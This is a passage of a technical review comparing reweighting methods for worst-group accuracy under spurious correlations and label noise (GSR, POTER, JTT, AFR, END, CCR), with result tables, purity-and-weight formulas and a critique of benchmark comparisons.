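−∇L_groupᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇L_group is the gradient of the group's average loss, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the example's unweighted loss, and H is again the Hessian of the weighted training loss. If the influence is negative, more weight on the example would lower the group's loss, so GSR raises the weight. It averages the influences over the groups, giving more say to groups with a high loss, and sets any weight that would become negative to zero. It then refits the last layer and repeats the process 50 or 100 times. The second stage takes about five minutes on Waterbirds and 15 on CivilComments.

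In each cell of the table, the first figure is WGA and the second is mean accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| DFR | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5 / 97.7 | 86.3 / 91.5 | 74.7 / 80.6 | 68.9 / 89.1 |
| GSR | 92.9 / 94.9 | 87.0 / 90.9 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 71.7 / 85.9 |

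DFR is the fairest comparison for GSR, because it uses the same labelled images but trains the last layer on them directly. GSR's WGA is one point higher than DFR's on average, almost entirely because of MultiNLI, and its mean accuracy is lower on three of the four data sets. JTT, which uses the group labels only for tuning, averaged 77.4% in WGA, while GSR averaged 82.5%. GSR's mean accuracy is 3 to 6 points lower than ERM's.

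On Waterbirds, the labelled target set has 600 images, while the set it helps to weight has 479. The target set also contains about 66 waterbirds on land, compared with about six in the weighted set, because the standard validation set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds. Holstege and colleagues avoided this by drawing their validation set from the training distribution, and DFR then reached only 82.3% on Waterbirds, instead of 92.9%. Results from methods that learn from the validation set therefore depend heavily on its group balance.

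Leaving out the Hessian lowers WGA by three points on average. The update then gives more weight to examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the target group's, without accounting for how far the parameters can move in that direction. A poor approximation of the Hessian may be worse than leaving it out. In a test on coloured digits with a network of about 5,000 parameters, retraining the whole network with an accurate inverse gave a WGA of 94.1%, compared with 91.2% for retraining the last layer alone. An approximation of the inverse that needed less computation gave 80.2%, slightly below ERM. For the network used on Waterbirds, storing the full matrix would take about two petabytes.

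The weights that produced the best models gave the groups unequal totals and varied widely within each group. On Waterbirds, the five images with the highest weights all came from minority groups and the five with the lowest all came from majority groups. When up to 40% of the class labels in the weighted set were wrong, GSR's WGA fell only slightly, because mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero. The network's other layers had been trained on correct labels, so this tested the effect of wrong labels only on the second stage.

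In another test, the first-stage training data contained no minority examples. GSR's WGA fell by 5.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.3 on MultiNLI, and DFR's fell by 3.8 and 7.8. ERM's WGA dropped to 32.6% and 9.0%. Networks trained without minority examples still learned features that a retrained last layer could use.

### Weights from optimal transport

POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, sets the weights without a first-stage classifier. It compares the training images with a reference set of held-out images that has the desired mix of groups. On Waterbirds, the reference set is the 599 minority images in the validation set (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land).

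Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, where movement is the mass moved multiplied by the distance it travels. POTER uses the squared distance between two images' features, taken from a network that has not been trained on the task. It solves the problem separately for each class, since otherwise a landbird on water might match a waterbird on water just because the backgrounds look alike. The solution gives each training image a potential, which measures how much the total movement would rise if that image had more mass. A high potential means the training set has too many images of that kind, relative to the reference set.

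For example, suppose that 95% of a class is on water, the reference set is half water and half land, and the transport cost is 1 for changing the background and 0 for keeping it. The lowest-cost plan moves 45% of the mass from water to land, and the potential of a water image is 1 higher than that of a land image. If only 60% of the class were on water, the plan would move 10% of the mass, but the difference in potential would still be 1. Apart from a small smoothing term in POTER's version, the potentials therefore show which images are over-represented but not by how much, so they are not estimates of a propensity.

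POTER standardises the potentials within each class, using the median and the typical deviation from it, and gives each image a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), where f is its potential. It then gives the classes equal total weight and caps the largest weights. The sharpness τ and the cap are tuned on validation WGA. The description defines τ as a multiple of the median potential, but that median would be zero after standardisation, so a reimplementation would have to follow the released code. The weights determine how often each image is drawn during training, and the whole network is trained in a single run.

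The table compares the resulting weights on Waterbirds with oracle weights that give all four groups equal totals.

| Group | Training images | Oracle weight | Mean POTER weight | Share of total POTER weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 23% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 6.32 | 24% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 10.19 | 12% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 1.87 | 41% |

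POTER balances the landbirds almost perfectly, but the average waterbird on land gets less than half its oracle weight. The bias-variance argument also implies a weight below the oracle's for such a small group, although nothing in POTER is designed to produce one. The weights also vary widely within groups. The middle half of the weights runs from 0.34 to 7.79 for landbirds on water and from 0.91 to 16.07 for waterbirds on land, so at least a quarter of the waterbirds on land have less weight than the average training image.

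With these weights, WGA on Waterbirds was 90.9%, close to the 90.6% for group DRO, which uses group labels for all the training data. POTER reached 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments. Replacing the potentials with each image's distance to its five nearest reference images lowered WGA on Waterbirds to 76.7%. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and a plain distance does not account for the limited mass at each reference image.

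### Wrong labels

Methods that upweight misclassified examples also upweight mislabelled ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* tests this by randomly flipping a share of the Waterbirds training labels. KNN-RAD, an earlier method designed for noisy labels, corrects each label using the labels of similar images and then retrains the last layer. The figures are worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Labels flipped | JTT | AFR | Group DRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
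|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird does not resemble the reference waterbirds, so POTER gives it little weight. True group labels did not protect group DRO from label noise, because it also concentrates on high-loss examples. With 30% of the labels flipped on CelebA, POTER reached 78.2%, KNN-RAD 70.2% and JTT 15.1%. On CivilComments, POTER, KNN-RAD and AFR were within half a point of one another at that noise level, probably because most of the improvement there comes from balancing the classes.

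The difference was larger when only minority labels were wrong. With 60% of them flipped, POTER's WGA was 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, compared with 7.5% and 63.7% for KNN-RAD. However, POTER's reference set depended on the kind of noise. It contained only minority images when the noise affected only minority groups, and equal numbers of majority and minority images when the noise affected all groups. A user would not usually know which kind of noise the data contain.

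### How much the reference set matters

On Waterbirds, WGA was 91.1% with a quarter of the 599 reference images and 89.8% with a tenth, or about 60 images. The other settings did not change, so tuning presumably still relied on group labels for the whole validation set. The results therefore show that a small reference set is enough to define the weights, but they don't show that the method needs few labels overall.

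Errors in the reference labels did moderate harm. When 30% of the class labels in the reference set were wrong, WGA fell to 82.5%. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the set by 3.5 to 1, so at that error rate about 60% of the images labelled as waterbirds were actually landbirds.

POTER also worked without group labels, reaching a WGA of 89.3% when it used the whole validation set as the reference and was tuned on mean validation accuracy. But the Waterbirds validation set has an even mix of backgrounds within each class. If it had the same mix as the training set, the two distributions would already match, and the potentials would carry little information about which group needs more weight.

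## When first-stage errors do not match the minority group

Weights from error counts equal the oracle weights only if the first-stage model misclassifies every minority example in a class and no majority examples. Real models get some minority examples right and some majority examples wrong, and mislabelled examples add more errors. Two error rates are enough to calculate the effect on the weights.

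### Purity sets the balance, size sets the variance

Let π be the minority's share of a class, a the first-stage model's error rate on the majority, and b its error rate on the minority. The error share is then

e = (1 − π)a + πb.

Class-share weights give each error 1/(2e) and each correct example 1/(2(1 − e)). Misclassified minority examples make up πb of the class, and correctly classified ones make up π(1 − b). Multiplying each fraction by its weight and adding them gives the minority's share of the class's total weight:

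πb/(2e) + π(1 − b)/(2(1 − e)).

This is also the minority's share of the weighted loss when both groups have the same average loss. With oracle weights, that share would be one half. The effective sample size is still 4e(1 − e) times the class size.

The fraction πb/e is the precision, or purity, of the error set, and b is its recall, both measured here for the minority of a single class. The first term is half the purity. The second is at most π/2 if the model errs at least as often on the minority as on the majority. When the minority is rare, its share of the weight is therefore little more than half the purity.

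The table applies the formulas to a class with a 5% minority.

| Error set | a | b | Purity | Minority's share of weight | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the minority | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| After moderate training | 2% | 40% | 51% | 27% | 15% |
| After longer training | 0.1% | 2% | 51% | 28% | 0.8% |
| Half the minority missing | 0% | 50% | 100% | 51% | 10% |
| The minority and as many majority examples | 5.3% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 36% |

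Longer training cuts both error rates by a factor of 20 here. Purity stays the same because the odds that an error comes from the minority are π/(1 − π) times b/a, which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The minority's share of the weight also barely changes. But in a class the size of the Waterbirds landbirds, 3,682 images, the number of errors drops from about 144 to 7, and the weight of each rises from 13 to 256. The variance therefore depends on the size of the error set, while purity mostly determines how far the weights rebalance the groups.

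High purity is hard to reach when the minority is rare. When the minority makes up 5% of the data, 90% purity requires an error rate on the minority 171 times the rate on the majority.

If the majority group has the higher error rate, error-count weights lower the minority group's share of the total weight instead of raising it. Among MultiNLI contradictions, JTT's first-stage model failed mainly on pairs without a negation, which are the majority, so these weights would lower the share of pairs with a negation from 16% to 13%.

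### Missed minority examples and false alarms

Kumar's view that recall matters more than precision does not follow from these formulas. If half the minority is missing from the error set, the other half receives nearly all of the group's weight, so the group's total stays at about 50% but the effective sample is smaller. If the error set instead contains the whole minority and an equal number of majority examples, the minority's total drops to 25%. With a fixed multiplier of 19, the correct ratio for a 5% minority, either mistake lowers the minority's share of the weight to 34%.

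In Kumar's Waterbirds results, the procedure flagged about twice as many images as the two minority groups contain, and worst-group accuracy still rose by 23.5 points. This rough check suggests that false alarms on that scale are tolerable, though the results for the separate groups are less reassuring.

| Group | Recall | Purity within its class | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, detected groups | Accuracy, true groups |
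|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 71% | 34% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 70% | 51% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Recall was the same for both groups, but weighting by the detected groups achieved 82% of the possible gain for waterbirds on land and only 27% for landbirds on water, where precision was lower. This gives no reason to neglect precision, but the comparison comes from a single run and is confounded because the weights also balance the classes, which by itself favours waterbirds.

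### What theory predicts about purity

A theorem in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives the purity, or the minority's share of the errors, for a first-stage model whose prediction matches the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε. Such a model has an error rate of ε on the majority and 1 − ε on the minority. If 95% of the examples follow the correlation and ε is 0.02, the purity is 72%, about 14 times the minority's 5% share of the data.

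The formula above turns that into only 36% of the weight, because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority and even a 2% error rate produces many false alarms. The theorem also uses one number for two error rates that can vary independently. A model with the same 2% error rate on the majority but a 40% error rate on the minority has a purity of 51%. The paper's own classifier, which sorts examples by whether an earlier stage predicted them correctly, sent 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men to its "hard" branches, both well below 98%.

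Human annotators who record the attribute wrongly with probability p create the same pattern, with a = p and b = 1 − p. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) derives the minority's true share of the data after balancing by such noisy groups. Doubling that expression converts it to a share of the class and gives the formula above. If the annotators get 5% of the attributes wrong, a 5% minority ends up with 25% of its class's weight, instead of the 50% it would get with correct labels.

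They also prove that WGA falls smoothly as p rises, reaching the ERM level at p = 1/2 and never going below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally large classes, a linear classifier with squared loss, and groups that differ only in their means. With unlimited data, the effective sample size has no effect, so under the theorem the moderately trained and longer-trained models in the table would score almost equally. The guarantee therefore does not cover error sets that are too small.

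### When to stop the first stage

Both error rates fall during training, so the first stage should stop when the model classifies the majority correctly but still fails on most of the minority. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that such a moment exists for a two-layer network on an XOR problem, where the label depends on two inputs jointly and a third input is spurious. Early in training, the sign of the network's output matches the spurious input on nearly all examples, so the error rate is near 0 on the majority (a ≈ 0) and near 1 on the minority (b ≈ 1). The time to reach that point is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a number of epochs that works at one learning rate may not work at another. Later, the spurious feature grows large enough to hinder learning of the real one.

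Bias amplification tries to prolong this period. In Li and colleagues' BAM, the effect grows with the coefficient on the extra variables. Extending the first stage from 80 to 120 epochs on Waterbirds lowered WGA by 13.3 points without the extra variables, 7.5 points with a coefficient of 20, and 1.7 points with a coefficient of 50.

The variables help mostly when the first stage stops at a poor point. When Li and colleagues tuned the number of epochs, WGA was 87.1% without the variables and 90.2% with them at the best coefficient. Part of BAM's advantage also comes from continuing to train the first-stage network, which beat training a new one with the same error set at every stopping point they tried.

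Li and colleagues choose when to stop the second stage, not the first, by minimising the accuracy difference between classes, which requires no group labels. For BAM, using this rule instead of validation worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 0.4 on MultiNLI, and did not change it on CivilComments.

The justification for this rule is that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than some amount, no two classes can either. The converse is false. On the Waterbirds validation set, where each class has an even mix of backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the background scores 50% on both classes but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The rule works only because the second stage has already moved the model away from such solutions.

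If the network learns the spurious feature slowly, there may be no good point to stop training. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built the SpuCoSun data set to test this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. The task is to recognise four kinds of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object that a diffusion model added to the picture. In the fast version, each kind of object has one form. Sports equipment, for example, is always a golf ball. In the slow version, sports equipment may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes the network longer to learn. In both versions, 98.5% of each class follows the correlation.

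| WGA | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE (clusters early outputs) | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL (searches for the most informative split) | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Balancing the true groups | 69.9% | 64.4% |

JTT scored within a point of balancing the true groups on the fast version but 14 points below it on the slow one. Joshi and colleagues found that inference methods assigned more minority images to the majority when the feature was learned slowly. They explain that the network then relies partly on the scene even early in training, which lowers b before a is small. Waterbirds and CelebA have quickly learned attributes, so results on them may overstate how well methods based on early mistakes work.

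Finding the best stopping point also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate normally requires running the full second stage. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy of the inferred groups on a validation set with group labels instead. This accuracy correlated with the final WGA, and using it to choose the stopping point reduced the compute needed for the search by a factor of about 100.

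Choosing the first-stage model by its accuracy at identifying groups can still lead to the wrong choice. On a validation set with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, a model with a = 10% and b = 90% identifies the group correctly 90% of the time, and a model with a = 2% and b = 70% only 84% of the time. But in a training class with a 5% minority, the second model gives the minority 33% of the weight, compared with 16% for the first. It would be better to measure a and b on the validation set and put them into the formula for the minority's weight. The formula also needs the minority share π, which is (e − a)/(b − a), where e is the model's error share in training, provided the model errs at similar rates on training and validation data.

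### Inferring the groups more precisely

If purity matters, a better detector should give a better final model. Han and Zou (2024) test this in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* with a method called GIC, which trains a classifier for the spurious attribute. The classifier's output should predict the label well in the training data, but its relation to the label should change as much as possible in a second data set with a different mix of groups. By contrast, a feature that determines the label would have the same relation to it in both data sets. The validation set can serve as the second data set, even without its labels.

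The next table gives WGA for the same second stages when the groups come from different sources. The GIC version shown uses the validation set's labels.

| Second stage and data set | ERM errors | EIIL's inference | GIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the minority, Waterbirds | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Copying the minority, CelebA | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Cutting groups to equal size, Waterbirds | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
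| Cutting groups to equal size, CelebA | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |

GIC was best in every row, but its advantage over ERM errors ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. The smallest gain came on Waterbirds from copying minority examples, the method closest to JTT, and was well within the run-to-run variation. GIC's groups also sometimes gave much lower accuracy than the true groups. Group DRO with true groups reached 89.9% on Waterbirds, almost ten points above the result with GIC's groups.

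Purity is hard to raise when the minority group is so small. In CelebA, blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1, so a detector that finds 80% of the blond men but also flags 5% of the blond women puts slightly more women than men in its "blond men" group. Of GIC's remaining errors on CelebA, 91.7% assigned women to the male group, typically women with short hair. Han and Zou note that such errors harm methods that resample the groups but do less harm to methods that blend pairs of images. They may even help the blending methods, because a short-haired woman is a useful substitute for a man when the aim is to separate hair colour from typically female features.

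### Wrong labels enter the error set

A model that has learned the task predicts a mislabelled example's true class, so the example counts as an error and receives a large weight. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites estimates that roughly 5% of labels in real-world data sets are wrong, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images.

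Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, of which 900 are from the majority, 50 are from the minority and 50 are mislabelled. With the error rates of the moderately trained model above, the error set would contain 18 majority examples, 20 minority examples and about 48 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples would then get 28% of the class's weight and the minority examples 13%.

Random label noise is worse for a small class, because many examples from a large class are mislabeled as belonging to it. The figures below are the expected results of flipping Waterbirds training labels at random.

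| Labels flipped | "Waterbirds" that are landbirds | "Waterbirds on land" that are landbirds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 27% | 87% |
| 20% | 45% | 94% |
| 30% | 59% | 96% |

Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by more than 60 to 1, so if even a small share of those landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds, they will outnumber the real waterbirds in the smallest group. Correct background labels would not help, because the extra weight would still go to a group made up mostly of landbirds.

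How much harm this does depends on the weighting formula. Suppose the first-stage model uses only the background, and a fraction η of the labels is wrong. With a fixed multiplier m, mislabeled landbirds on land outweigh correctly labeled ones once mη exceeds 1 − η. At JTT's multiplier of 100, this happens with only 1% noise. Error-count weights are safer because errors never get more than half of a class's weight. With two equally large classes, the right label keeps the larger weight as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With unequal classes, the wrong label can get more weight, as it would for waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds dataset with 20% noise.

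Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, measured the collapse of JTT on Waterbirds shown in an earlier table. Mean accuracy fell along with WGA, from 86.5% with clean labels to 13.5% with 20% noise. With two classes, 13.5% accuracy means the model had learned to give the opposite answer. At 10% noise the mean was still 67.0%, so noise harms training less than the calculation suggests, perhaps because early stopping keeps the final model from fitting all the copied labels.

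Learning from Failure, which weights examples by the loss of a biased network, failed at an even lower noise level on CelebA. Its WGA dropped from 78.8% to 8.0% with 10% label noise, while ERM's stayed between 47% and 49% at every noise level. An unweighted model can therefore be much safer when labels are noisy.

### Keeping wrong labels out

Making the first stage more robust to label noise does not solve the problem. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a robust model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so the mislabelled examples stay in the error set. A remedy has to change either the selection rule or the labels.

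Oh and colleagues' method, END, instead copies the examples about which the first-stage model is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. This entropy does not depend on the recorded label. A landbird on land with the wrong label has a high loss, but a good model is confident about it, so END does not copy it. In an image of a landbird on water, the bird and the background point to different classes, so the model is uncertain.

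This requires a model that neither memorises wrong labels nor becomes overconfident. END trains it with a loss that limits the influence of badly predicted examples. It also penalises confident predictions and averages the predictions of several versions of the network. With 30% label noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the images END selected came from minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

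Selecting by entropy conflicts with using a deliberately biased classifier. A network that used only the background would confidently misclassify a landbird on water, so the entropy of its prediction would be low. END needs a first-stage model that has learned something about both the bird and the background.

Oh and colleagues also tested the methods on naturally noisy data, predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On the Davis data set, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 with ERM, 1.20 after copying the examples with the highest loss, and 0.79 with END. Copying high-loss examples can thus do worse than ERM even when no noise has been added, although the results varied considerably between runs.

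Another option is to clean the labels first, but cleaning methods tend to treat hard examples as mislabelled. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) found that these methods discard minority examples along with the mislabelled ones. It recommends giving the minority more weight so that the loss on those examples falls, then removing the examples whose loss is still high.

The label-spreading paper cleans the labels first, replacing each one with the majority vote of the k most similar examples, as measured by the features of a trained network. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and 20% of the labels are wrong, a vote among 5 gives the wrong answer 5.8% of the time and a vote among 21 about 0.1% of the time. Noisier labels require more neighbours. However, a minority example may lie closer to the other class, and the vote then gives it the wrong label.

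Stromberg and colleagues added this step to two methods that retrain only the last layer. RAD trains a heavily penalised linear classifier, so it mainly picks up the spurious attribute, and then upweights the examples it misclassifies by a tuned factor. SELF, which LaBonte and colleagues proposed, retrains only on a class-balanced selection of the highest-loss errors. The table gives WGA at three noise levels and includes END's results from Oh and colleagues.

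| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| RAD after label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| SELF after label spreading | 92.7% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
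| Upweighting the true groups | 91.6% | 90.9% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% |

SELF had the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds with clean labels but the lowest with 10% label noise. Noise hurts it because the misclassified examples with the highest loss are the most likely to be mislabelled. Label spreading recovered most of the lost accuracy for both SELF and RAD, but SELF's WGA still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points on CelebA at 10% noise. On CivilComments, RAD's WGA held up to 20% noise but fell to 54.4% at 30%. With label spreading, it was 78.6% at 30% noise.

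These experiments favoured label spreading in two ways. The feature network was trained on clean labels, and the noisy examples came from the validation set, where each Waterbirds class has an even mix of backgrounds. Mislabelled landbirds are therefore much less likely to outnumber the waterbirds on land, which helps explain why upweighting the true groups also worked well. RAD with label spreading did much worse on Waterbirds at 30% noise in the optimal-transport comparison described earlier, where it appears as KNN-RAD.

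Every method in the table also used clean validation data with group labels to choose its settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that small set.

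## How the estimators compare in mean and worst-group accuracy

The cleanest way to compare estimators is to change only the weights. Zhou and Zhu did this in their ablation of CCR on the Yelp reviews, replacing the error-count weights with AFR's and then with JTT's. The last column of the table gives the fraction that best fits each worst-group accuracy.

| Version | Mean accuracy | WGA | Fitting fraction |
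|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.00% | 85.00% | 204/240 |
| Error-count weights only | 92.10% | 85.71% | 198/231 |
| Penalty and PNS term, no weights | 92.35% | 87.01% | 201/231 |
| The same, with error-count weights | 92.60% | 88.74% | 205/231 |
| The same, with AFR's weights | 92.65% | 89.16% | 214/240 |
| The same, with JTT's weights | 92.50% | 88.31% | 204/231 |

### A difference of single reviews

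Every mean accuracy in the ablation is a multiple of 0.05%, which is consistent with a test set of 2,000 reviews. If the test set is that size, the models with error-count, AFR and JTT weights classified 1,852, 1,853 and 1,850 reviews correctly, respectively. The worst-group accuracies are consistent with one group of 231 reviews and another of 240.

These sizes are inferred, because Zhou and Zhu list group counts only for the training set, but they agree with how the data were made. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite the reviews. A review with a rating of 2 had a 25% chance of being put in Shakespeare's style, and a review with a rating of 4 had a 75% chance. If the test set has 1,000 reviews of each rating, each minority group should have about 250, give or take 14.

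In a group of 231 reviews, one review changes accuracy by 0.43 points, so the model classified one fewer review correctly with JTT's weights than with error counts. The comparison with AFR's weights is less direct because they produced a different worst group. With AFR's weights, the model must have classified at least 206 of the 231 reviews correctly, or that group would have been the worst. Its lead in that group could also be one review.

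With 205 of 231 reviews classified correctly, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.1 points. Comparing two models on the same reviews is more precise, because only the reviews on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagreed on 12 of the 231, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points.

Accuracy also varies between training runs, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, with a fixed random seed. Idrissi and colleagues ran each of theirs five times and found standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.0 points on MultiNLI and CivilComments. If the standard deviation is one point for each model, the standard error of the difference rises to about 2.1 points. The ablation therefore shows no difference between the estimators, but a true gap of up to four points in either direction would be compatible with it. If the models disagreed at the same rate on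 a worst group of about 2,000 reviews, the sampling part of the error would fall to half a point. Reducing the rest would require several seeds.

### Why this test had little to find

Adding error-count weights to the penalty and the PNS term raised WGA by 1.7 points, or four more reviews classified correctly. Adding them to the penalty alone raised it from 86.58% to 87.01%, or one more review. Adding the weights to ERM raised WGA by 0.7 points, while adding the penalty to ERM raised it by 1.6. If weighting has such a small effect here, the choice of weighting formula probably does too.

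One reason is that the correlation is mild. Weights from the true group shares would be only about 2 for the minority reviews. In the original data, which have five ratings, every review rated 1 is in Hemingway's style and every review rated 5 is in Shakespeare's. BERT's accuracy on that version fell from 60.4% to 33.3% when Zhou, Tang and colleagues reversed the correlation in the test set. Zhou and Zhu kept only ratings 2 and 4, which left out the strongest part of the correlation. Weighting could not have corrected that part, because ratings 1 and 5 have no minority examples to upweight.

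The three sets of weights may also have been more similar than their formulas suggest. The published settings omit the multiplier for JTT's weights and the exponent for AFR's. AFR's formula gives nearly equal weights to all reviews of a class if the exponent is small or if the first-stage model has fitted its training reviews.

### CCR against the complete methods

Zhou and Zhu also compared CCR with complete versions of JTT and AFR. They ran all the methods themselves on the Yelp and beer reviews.

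| Method | Yelp, mean | Yelp, WGA | Beer, mean | Beer, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.00% | 85.00% | 95.38% | 90.00% |
| JTT | 92.10% | 85.83% | 95.54% | 90.00% |
| AFR | 92.05% | 85.42% | 95.06% | 92.00% |
| CCR | 92.60% | 88.74% | 95.30% | 93.04% |

On Yelp, the first three methods differ by at most two correctly classified reviews in a group of 240. On the beer reviews, JTT's 90% and AFR's 92% are consistent with 45 and 46 correct out of 50. A group of that size is plausible, because the mean accuracies are consistent with a test set of roughly 1,250 reviews and the rarest group makes up 5% of the training set. If the group does have 50 reviews, AFR's lead is a single review, and each score has a standard error of about four points.

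JTT's and AFR's weights did better inside CCR than in their own methods. On Yelp, JTT scored 85.83% as a complete method, and its weights scored 88.31% inside CCR. For AFR, the scores were 85.42% and 89.16%. These gains of 2.5 and 3.7 points are larger than the 0.85-point spread among the three sets of weights inside CCR. The differences are still small for groups of this size, but they suggest that the rest of the method matters at least as much as the weights.

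Zhou and Zhu also used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of the input, to measure how much each model relied on the spurious comments in the beer reviews. Over 200 test reviews, these comments had an average absolute SHAP value of about 0.0016 with ERM, 0.0028 with JTT, 0.0015 with AFR and 0.0002 with CCR. By this measure, JTT relied on them more than ERM did. But SHAP values also depend on the scale of a model's output, so CCR's values could be small for the relevant palate comments too. The results cover only the spurious comments, so they can't rule this out.

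### The common benchmarks

For MultiNLI and CivilComments, Zhou and Zhu took their comparison figures from Qiu and colleagues, who had taken the ERM and JTT figures from Liu and colleagues. The next table therefore names the original source of each result. All figures are WGA in percent.

| Method | Results from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
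| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| JTT | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| AFR | Qiu and colleagues | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| CCR | Zhou and Zhu | – | – | 75.2 | 70.7 |
| True groups, weighted sampling | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
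| True groups, cut to equal size | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Liu and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

AFR's worst-group accuracy differs from the original JTT results by an average of 1.5 points, with AFR ahead on three of the four benchmarks. The two sets of JTT results differ by an average of 3.3 points. Comparing estimators across papers therefore means looking for an effect smaller than that of running the same method in different code.

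The ERM baseline differs even more between the two papers, with WGA 12.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 32.5 points higher on CelebA in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. Both papers chose ERM's settings by validation WGA, so much of the gap probably comes from which settings they tried. For example, Idrissi and colleagues searched batch sizes down to 2, and the best ERM run on Waterbirds used a batch size of 4. JTT's average gain over ERM falls from 16.2 points to 0.6 with the stronger baseline.

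Qiu and colleagues tested whether AFR's 0.8-point lead over JTT on MultiNLI was statistically significant and obtained a p-value of 0.07. The JTT result was published without a standard deviation, so they treated its 72.6% as exact. If JTT varies between runs by 1.9 points, as Idrissi and colleagues found on this data set, the lead is less than half a standard error.

CCR leads the better of JTT and AFR by 1.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.4 on CivilComments. Both leads are within the usual variation between runs, but CCR also came first on the two smaller data sets, and coming first on all four would be unlikely if the methods were equally good and equally well tuned. Any real advantage comes from CCR as a whole, since the ablation found no advantage from its weights. The CivilComments scores may also not be comparable, because Zhou and Zhu list four groups for this data set, whereas the usual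 score covers sixteen. The minimum over four broad groups is normally higher than the minimum over sixteen narrower ones.

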